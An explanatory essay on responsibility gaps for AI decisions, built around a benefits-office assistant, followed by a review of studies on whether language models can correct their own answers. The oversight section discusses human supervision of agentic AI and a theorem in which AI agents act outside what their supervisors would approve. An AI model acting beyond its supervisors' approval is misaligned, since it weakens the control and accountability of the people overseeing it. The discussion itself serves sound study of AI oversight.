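Matthias begins with ordinary machines, for which responsibility goes to whoever had control. A manufacturer's manual sets out what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for it within those limits. The same applies to a candle, even though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting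 half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since it went into service, and nobody in the building had told it to do anything unusual.

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
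2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of what it does.
4. Some of these acts do harm for which someone ought to be responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
6. Society therefore faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

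The premise about learning fits the lift better than the benefits assistant. Developers normally fix a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before releasing it, so the assistant does not retrain itself on the office's files. It is still hard to predict, because nobody can foresee every file it will receive or work out from its weights what it will write. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that opaque systems and complicated organisations can produce responsibility gaps even without learning.

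Matthias also sets a high standard for prediction. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best, but Matthias dismisses this knowledge because it does not rule out errors. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know only as rates. The caseworker, for example, may be responsible for signing refusals unread. Matthias does accept that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers. At most, then, the gap covers the machine's particular action, not the decision to sell or use the machine.

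Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagines a weapon that chooses to bomb enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. Its designers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, the officer who sent it out did not pick the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines.

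### Accidents and acceptable risks

Matthias hardly defends the premise that someone ought to be responsible, and people who deny the gap usually deny this premise. His own examples include a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He says nobody is responsible and society simply bears the loss. It is not obvious why the lift should be treated differently.

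Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer make the premise explicit in their definition of a responsibility gap, which Da Silva sets out. There is a gap only if it seems fitting to hold someone to account to some degree, and either there is nobody whom it is fitting to hold to account, or those people cannot fittingly be held to account to that degree. According to Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Köhler and colleagues and Daniel Tigard regard cases like the lift as mere accidents, for which nobody should look for a culprit. Tigard adds that other practices, such as giving reasons, can serve some of the purposes that people expect blame to serve.

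Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be culpable for some harms, but deny that this is new or always wrong. Bridges, for example, sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think society can accept such failures if a technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if its makers keep failures as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question. Engineers already agree on standards of care for bridges, while the dispute about AI is largely over whether anyone can set such standards for it.

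Peter Königs questions whether a responsibility gap, if one exists, would be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons to think it would. If designers and users can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also stop believing that anyone can put wrongs right, or look for a scapegoat.

The deniers seem to be right about the lift. On Johannes Himmelreich's definition, also in Da Silva's survey, there is a gap only if a very simple kind of agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who did the same thing would be. A human lift operator who was sensibly serving the whole building would not be to blame for one long wait, so the lift leaves no gap. But a clerk who added excluded back pay to a claimant's income would probably be careless. If the office let the assistant send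 its letters without any caseworker involved, the same mistake would be one that people normally expect someone to answer for.

The responsibility gap is harder to find when a caseworker is involved. Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, argues that AI does not exempt its users from responsibility, since it neither coerces them nor overpowers them as a natural disaster would. In her example, a person must decide whether to adopt an unseen animal using a system that estimates how likely it is to be a dog rather than a wolf. The system has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Babushkina thinks that a responsible user has to evaluate the reasons for a decision before acting on such a figure. The caseworker could have done so in a few minutes by opening the payslips. The person considering the animal would find it much harder,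 because the reported success rate does not reveal the snow in the training pictures.

### Gaps in different kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. He described the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. "Accountability" here is close to what Shoemaker and Smith call answerability. A public accountability gap exists when public bodies fail to explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a court. An active responsibility gap, which concerns the future, exists when people who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

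The benefits office could close any one of these gaps and leave the others open. If its managers decide that the caseworker was careless and discipline him, that closes the culpability gap, at least if the blame is fair. But he may still be unable to tell the woman why her income came out at 1,550, so the gap in moral accountability remains.

Suppose the assistant's records show the sum, and the caseworker explains it to the claimant and apologises. The claimant might still want the council to find out how many others lost money in the same way, and the supplier might refuse to disclose how the system works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare. They also say that caseworkers used to have a good deal of discretion over the people they dealt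 with. When an office automates, much of it passes to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, and the public rarely sees their work.

Even full disclosure would not help the next claimant if the office manager sincerely believed that checking the arithmetic was the supplier's job, because the manager would not recognize the obligation to check. A caseworker who knew he should check but could not resist the pressure of forty files would have a different problem, and better ethics training would do little for him if his caseload stayed the same.

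John Danaher describes another mismatch, which he calls the retribution gap. People who suffer a wrong often want someone to be punished, but a robot that causes harm is not a fit subject for punishment, and the people around it may not deserve any. The woman could have her arrears, a clear explanation and a new checking procedure, and still want someone to suffer for what happened. The office can close the first three gaps without satisfying this desire, and perhaps it should not try to. Da Silva separates the retribution gap from responsibility gaps because an unmet wish for punishment does not show that anyone's responsibility is missing.

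Da Silva also doubts that the four gaps belong together, because requiring AI to be explainable might improve public accountability but do nothing about culpability. That seems a reason to keep the gaps distinct, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do. They also make the stronger claim that addressing one gap often means attending to the others. This is plausible for the benefits office, where an investigator would have to find out who understood what before fairly blaming anyone.

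### Organisations and many hands

Gaps of this kind are older than AI. On March 6, 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find any individual seriously enough at fault. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

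Philip Pettit describes a three-person committee in an employee-owned firm. The committee must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure, and it will do so only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the cut bearable? | Favours the cut overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
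| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member opposes the cut, but the committee imposes it because each question has a two-to-one majority. An employee who feels wronged cannot easily blame any member. Pettit's solution is to hold the group itself responsible.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposedly new gap from AI always reduces to one of these older problems. Either it is a case of many hands, or people must accept that collectives can be responsible agents. The benefits office example partly supports this, because the office can apologise, pay the arrears and change its procedures, and it will still be there when the woman appeals. But holding the office responsible does not settle who inside it should have done what, and that is harder to establish from opaque software than from the minutes of a committee meeting.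 Matthias now puts more weight on organisations, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Kiener's case for abundance

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible. By responsibility he means answerability. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. They need not be at fault, so Kiener calls this answerability strict. He therefore rejects Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control and foresight.

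Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener disagrees, starting from John Gardner's point that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had an obligation to protect pedestrians. He took every precaution, but a child still died, so he too should do the next best thing. He would disrespect the family if he called the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement of his part, an account of what happened and an assurance that he was being careful, and they are entitled to demand these. Kiener presents strict answerability as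 the best explanation of this, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

AI systems put many people in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a car that crashes because of both Carol's software, which speeds it up when the road looks clear but sometimes misclassifies a gap in fog as a clear road, and the fuel-saving tyres Dan fitted, which grip badly in the wet. Following Michael Zimmerman, Kiener denies that responsibility is like a pie, with each person's slice shrinking as more people share it. Neither Carol nor Dan can use the other's part in the crash as an excuse. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but it does not remove it. By the same reasoning, the woman at the benefits office could demand an answer from the caseworker, the manager who gave him forty files, the people who tested the assistant and the engineers who built it.

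Kiener says that this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. The second half seems overstated. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first, and if so, starting with the office and the man who signed the letter is not arbitrary. Being asked for an explanation is also a fairly light burden compared with being punished.

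A more serious worry is that the woman might hear a dozen people each truthfully say they did their best. Kiener replies that anyone who still sees a gap must explain what need for responsibility remains once people have actually answered for what they did. If their answers reveal a fault, blame can follow. Kiener's challenge is a fair one to people who assume that every harm requires a culprit. But as Da Silva points out, an explanation does not obviously fill a culpability gap when the victim needs redress.

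### Taking responsibility

Kiener and David Enoch hold that a person can also take responsibility by declaring it. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by saying so. Kiener now answers that the person was already answerable, and that the declaration gives others permission to hold that person to account without being unfair. This offers a way out of his dilemma, since someone who volunteers cannot complain of being singled out.

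Trystan Goetze proposes something similar for people who build computer systems. Parents often apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they supervised the child properly, because their lives are closely connected to what the child does. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement" and argues that computing professionals have a similar connection to their systems, so they should take responsibility for what the systems do even when they are not to blame.

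This gives the assistant's designers a reason not to walk away. It is less useful for finding out who is responsible, because a supplier can announce that it takes full responsibility and then do nothing, or a manager can press a junior colleague to volunteer. The declaration has to commit the person to something, such as reopening the files, and the person has to have the power to do it.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

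Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents no acceptable division of responsibility exists. For each type of outcome, each agent i receives a share of responsibility, written ρᵢ. The division has to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** An agent whose actions have no causal effect on the outcome gets no share.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** No agent's share is larger than κᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and knew at the time.
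3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The conflict arises when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when the assistant drafts a letter, the caseworker questions it and the assistant replies. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two autonomy scores between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply each agent's two scores and call the smallest product in the loop Λ. They argue that the loop has outcomes that nobody in it can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ.

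If the loop has n members, the foreseeability bound limits their combined shares to n(1 − Λ). Nobody outside the loop has any effect on these outcomes, so by attributability nobody outside can take up the rest. Completeness requires a total of 1. All this is possible only if

n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or equivalently Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n.

For the caseworker and the assistant, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the assistant's two scores were 0.8 and 0.75, Λ would be 0.6. Each could then bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, leaving 0.2 unassigned. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a trading firm, the smallest loop has three members and a threshold of about 0.667. The firm's Λ starts just below that, at 0.621, and raising it to 0.7 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom. Where people review AI output without feeding anything back, there is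 no loop and the theorem does not apply.

Simulations of 3,000 random groups matched the theorem, but they used the theorem's own formula to calculate the leftover share. They therefore tested the theorem's internal consistency, not whether its axioms are reasonable.

The foreseeability bound is the axiom to doubt first. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills them. The death had a foreseeable probability of one in six, so under the axiom he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Completeness then fails even though there is only one agent and no loop or AI. Similarly, a caseworker who thinks one in fifty of the refusals they leave unread is wrong could bear at most 2% of the responsibility for a wrong one. Responsibility may well require foreseeing a risk, but it does not follow that the size of the risk limits the degree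 of responsibility.

These cases also cast doubt on Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the agents' κᵢ values add up to at least 1, which is not true for the man with the revolver. The limit of 1 − Λ also looks too strict. If the assistant refused nearly every claim with an irregular payment, the caseworker could predict a refusal without knowing anything about how the assistant reached it.

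Another critic could drop completeness, and Kiener's argument against the pie gives a reason to. If Carol and Dan are both fully responsible for the crash, their shares do not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, the legal rule that lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm that cannot be divided among them. That rule seems to fit Kiener's view better than theirs. They consider requiring the shares to add up only to some smaller total γ, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n but does not remove it. They also accept that the contradiction disappears if the requirement to have caused the outcome applies to the group as a whole rather than to each member.

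### Meaningful human control

An alternative is to design systems so that people keep the kind of control that responsibility requires. This challenges Matthias's premise that makers and operators of such machines must lose it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour this approach, called meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

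Tracking depends on whose reasons count and which of their reasons count. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons, those close to the action, such as reasons to brake or change lanes, and still fail to follow a distal one, such as its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the benefits assistant might track the caseworker's proximal wish for a finished letter but not the office's distal aim of paying people who qualify. The tracing condition could also fail, even if the caseworker signed every page. If nobody had told him that the assistant made mistakes with irregular payments, he did not understand what it could do, and he risked becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system he only partly controls.

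AI agents that carry out long tasks make this harder, because checking every step would defeat the purpose of using them. Baum and colleagues discuss an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. They propose that she set out beforehand the rules it must follow, the values it should respect and when it must consult her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise these instructions. They hold her strictly answerable for what the agent does because she had this chance to take precautions.

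Baum and colleagues list four places where such an arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The list helps to locate responsibility in the benefits office. The managers may never have specified that back pay does not count. If they did, the supplier may have mistranslated the rule when configuring the assistant, or the assistant may have had the right rule and not complied with it. Or the mistake may have been visible in the records for months without anyone inspecting them. Each failure points to different people, though if the assistant did not follow a clear rule, someone still has to decide how much testing the supplier should have done.

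### Statements that nobody made

Language models raise a problem that lifts do not, because they produce what look like statements and promises. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday has an obligation to that friend to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. When the caseworker reads in the assistant's output that its figures are correct, it is unclear who has this obligation to him. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the cases of the lift and the autonomous weapon because the obligation is to a particular listener and the gap may exist even if no damage results.

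The most common view is that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for the people or the company behind it. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions, such as ordering chocolate from Amazon through its Alexa assistant, but rejects it for conversation in general. He imagines a future Alexa that is still learning about its owner. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon warned that the device would need time to learn, its technicians find no defect, and nobody at the company said the oven would be on.

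Löhr argues that people cannot dismiss this gap as an accident. A lift's delay is still a delay if nobody is responsible for it, but a promise that commits nobody is hard to make sense of. He concludes that either chatbots do not really make statements and promises, in which case people have no words for what chatbots do, or people should broaden their idea of responsibility to include some chatbots. He prefers the second option.

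His case against the proxy view seems too quick. When a station's departure board lists a train that has already left, nobody chose to tell the passengers that, but the railway still owes them an explanation. Löhr might answer that a board does not adapt to each passenger. But his argument relies heavily on Amazon's warning that the device must learn, and the supplier of an assistant with fixed weights has less of an excuse. The refusal letter is an even easier case, because once the caseworker signs it, the office has told the woman that she does not qualify, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence.

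The proxy view is weakest for the assistant's passing remarks to the caseworker, such as "the refusal stands". It would be odd to say that an engineer who had never heard of the woman asserted this about her claim. Saying that the assistant asserted it hardly helps, because the caseworker gains little from an apology from a system that may have nothing at stake in being right. For some purposes, he might do better to treat the sentence like an instrument reading and ask the supplier how often such readings are wrong.

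### Decisions that a person owes to someone

Sometimes it is wrong to hand over the decision at all. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that doctors and judges owe something to the particular patient or defendant in front of them. When someone receives a life sentence or loses cover for life-saving treatment, a person who appreciates what this means for them should make the decision and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reports an AI system's output does not bear that weight, even if every human expert would have passed the same sentence.

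Susienka describes a gap that opens even when the decision is right and there is an obvious person to ask, unlike Matthias's, which opens when something goes wrong and nobody is responsible. She thinks the defendant is denied recognition as a moral equal, and the judge gradually loses the habit of making such judgements. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones.

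Susienka's weakest argument is that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that people deserve a judgement about themselves rather than a report on people like them. Doctors rely on evidence from similar patients all the time, and ignoring it would not show a patient more respect. Her point about who should take up the decision does not depend on this argument.

The main difficulty with a right to a human decision is that more patients could receive the wrong treatment if an AI system made fewer mistakes than doctors do. Danaher (2022) also argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. Susienka holds that bearing this burden is part of what the decision-maker owes the other person. The two views conflict most sharply when every option is terrible, for example when a hospital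 has one ventilator and two patients who need it.

The benefits refusal is not a tragic choice, because the rule gives a clear answer. The case also shows that having a human make the decision is not enough. The caseworker signed the letter himself but never looked at the woman's circumstances, so he gave her no more recognition than the assistant would have. To give her what Susienka describes, the office would have to let him spend longer on each file, which it may have bought the assistant to avoid.

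## Experiments in which models revise their own answers

An office that cannot give its caseworkers more time for each file might instead ask the assistant to check its own letters. Since about 2022, researchers have tested whether models can check their own work, mostly on questions with known answers.

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to avoid harmful answers. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and then rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Two methods from 2023 use revision after training. In Self-Refine, the model comments on its own answer and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, the model receives feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, such as the result of running its code. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong and reads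 the note before trying again. Researchers reported improvements from all three methods.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement on reasoning tasks to how the tests had been run. Some experiments, including Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round of revision cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%, perhaps because the wrong options looked plausible and the request for a review encouraged the model to switch.

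Huang and colleagues objected that Self-Refine's feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. They reran a test in which a model had to write text using a given set of concepts, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller description in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

Constitutional AI also gives the model a principle that it didn't have when it wrote its first answer, so a better second answer doesn't show that the model would have found the fault unaided. This hardly matters if the aim is to produce better training examples.

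Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, used these complaints to set a standard for fair tests, which must start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information it will have when revising. Judging work up to May 2024 by this standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Revision worked when models had dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or large-scale training in correction. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the hard part is producing good feedback.

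Since then, researchers have paid more attention to which answers change and in which direction. They have also compared different kinds of tasks and studied models trained to check their own work.

### Counting what revision gains and loses

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share *a* of them right. Revision can then change the score in two ways. It turns some of the (1 − a)N wrong answers into right ones, and the share it fixes is the recovery rate, *r*. It also turns some of the aN right answers into wrong ones, and that share is the harm rate, *h*. The model gains (1 − a)rN right answers and loses ahN. Dividing the difference by N gives

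change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this identity to separate the gains and losses that an overall score combines. On GSM8K, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B first got 230 of the 1,319 problems right and 1,089 wrong. Revision fixed 381 of the wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and made 44 of the right ones wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. With *a* at 17.4%, the recoveries add 28.89 points and the harmful changes subtract 3.34, which gives the net gain of about 25.5 points that Zhang reports.

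At the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would lose about 14 points (0.10 × 0.350 − 0.90 × 0.191 = −0.137), because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to lose. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the two terms are equal, which happens at a starting accuracy of a = r/(r + h), here about 65%.

A better model would probably have different rates, but it may still lose accuracy by revising its answers, even if its harm rate is lower. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also had a recovery rate of 35.0%, and its harm rate was only 5.4%. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had started at 89.3%, above its break-even point of about 87%.

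The small Llama's gain is less impressive than it looks, because its starting score of 17.4% is very low for that model. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured a Llama model of the same size and generation at 40.2% on MATH-500, which has harder problems. Zhang's prompts or length limits probably contributed to the low starting score. If so, the test does not meet Kamoi and colleagues' standard, and the model could have solved some of the 381 recovered problems on its first attempt.

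Zhang had 29 open models reconsider their answers on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. On BoolQ, Zhang also gave 11 of the models five versions of the instruction, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral version lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer produced more new mistakes than new corrections.

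One remedy is to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers, or gates, to decide whether to ask for a revision based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when the model revised every answer, and rose to 86.0% when a gate chose which ones to revise. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with a gate it stayed at 56.1%. Even when Zhang chose between a gate, always revising and never revising for each setting, accuracy fell in 10 of the 82 settings. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because he cannot confirm from the surviving records that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to build it.

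The surrounding software can also make a model look steadier than it is. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, Zhang's program kept the old answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change, and in 432 cases it kept the answer because the output contained no usable verdict.

### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

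In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had more success by choosing tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Their clearest case is SAT (satisfiability), a type of problem that gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and asks for values that satisfy all of them. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through the list.

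All five models tested improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all the problems, but on up to 13.25% in two sets of difficult reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. Within one of those sets, revision tended to help more on question types that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how checkable each type was.

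Stav and colleagues give their flips as shares of all questions. Converting them into recovery and harm rates makes them comparable with Zhang's:

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Large, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
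| Gemini Pro, open-ended reasoning (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

The final column shows a small gain for Haiku, in the last row, but only because it had so few right answers to lose. It abandoned about three-quarters of them, which looks more like guessing again than correcting. Gemini Pro, by contrast, almost never abandoned a right answer but fixed few wrong ones. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already have done much of its checking before it answers.

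Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words, has no single right clue for a turn. Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports a similar weakness on an open-ended task. Under set constraints, models had to produce or find trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test reflective thinking. Reflection raised the pass rate, but in 85% of attempts that followed a failure, the model failed again in the same way. Telling a model to try again worked about as well as most of the more elaborate instructions to reflect.

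The benefits letter falls between these tasks. Once the assistant has the right rule, checking a three-month average is about as easy as checking a SAT answer. But if it has misunderstood which payments count, redoing the sum will give 1,550 again.

### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models directly to correct their answers. Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers a problem twice, and the reward includes a bonus for a second answer that improves on the first. A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one loses reward, which addresses the problem Huang and colleagues found.

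Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, found a less resource-intensive way to teach models to recover from mistakes. They collected a model's failed attempts at maths problems, cut each one off halfway and had the model continue from there several times. They trained the model only on the continuations that reached the right answer, so that it learned to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after the same amount of training on ordinary correct solutions. In a related study, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training in verification also made models better at repairing mistakes that experimenters had planted in their working, and reduced the number of tokens they needed to solve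 a problem.

Such training may raise a model's score mainly by improving its first answers, rather than its ability to correct them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took worked solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, because the model that wrote them had kept going back over it. They cut the solutions off after the first appearance, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two models on each version, with the same total amount of text. Models trained on the versions with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher on average than those trained on the versions with the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better corrections. Perhaps seeing several routes to one answer teaches a model more about solving the problem than about catching mistakes.

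Telling a model that already checks its answers to check them again can make its answers worse. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several revision methods on five sets of puzzles and maths problems. Self-Refine lowered the average score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 61%, and Reflexion lowered it to 55%. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell less, from 73% to 70% with Self-Refine and 72% with Reflexion. Both models improved with Wan and colleagues' own method, in which the model sets out the task's variables and constraints before trying again. This method might also help the benefits assistant, which would have to state what counts as income before redoing the sum.

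### Reflection inside reasoning traces

A reasoning model's trace is the working it writes before its final answer. Traces often contain phrases such as "wait, let me check", and in 2025 DeepSeek-R1's developers highlighted passages where the model seemed to suddenly realise something and change its approach. Several groups have since asked whether these passages improve the answer.

Models mostly keep their first answer. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find every point in a trace where a possible answer appeared, and counted everything after the first as reflection. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of maths problems, over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before or another correct form of it, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Long,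 Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at checks made anywhere in the working and found much the same. They separate rethinking, where the model changes its approach, from rechecking, where it goes over a result it already has. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed that result.

A high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. If nine in ten intermediate results are right, a perfect checker would confirm nine in ten. The models' faults are that they reflect more on easier problems than on harder ones, as both groups found, and that their accuracy improves little for the amount of text.

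Traces that change direction are often less accurate than those that don't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro examined over a million traces, mainly from small models, and found a real change of strategy in only about 6% of them. On maths problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with such a change and 32.7% of those without. Hard problems could cause both more changes and more errors, but a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for the problem.

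The timing of backtracking also seems to matter. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) had one model produce 6,000 traces on 60 competition problems. The first serious backtracking tended to come earlier in successful traces. On the 2024 problems, it came after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 in unsuccessful traces. In the last 5% of a trace, a step was roughly five times as likely to be a backtrack if the final answer was wrong. So a model can backtrack early and still get the answer right, but repeated backtracking near the end suggests that the model hasn't found a working approach. The study is observational, so it can't show whether late backtracking causes failures or only accompanies them.

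Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, are more pessimistic about later attempts. They compared the first complete solution in a trace with the ones after it. Excluding cases where every solution was right, later solutions corrected a wrong first one in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases and went wrong after a right one in 13.0% to 21.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that a model can follow a right solution with a wrong one but still give the right answer at the end, which would count as a failure in *FoE* but not in Kang and colleagues' study.

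The written trace does not always show where a correction happened. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' working and let them continue. Three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem without correcting the mistake in the trace in 55% to 78% of cases. They wrote out a correction in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B wrote out corrections much more often. The effect persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, which suggests that the models were not simply ignoring the trace and starting afresh.

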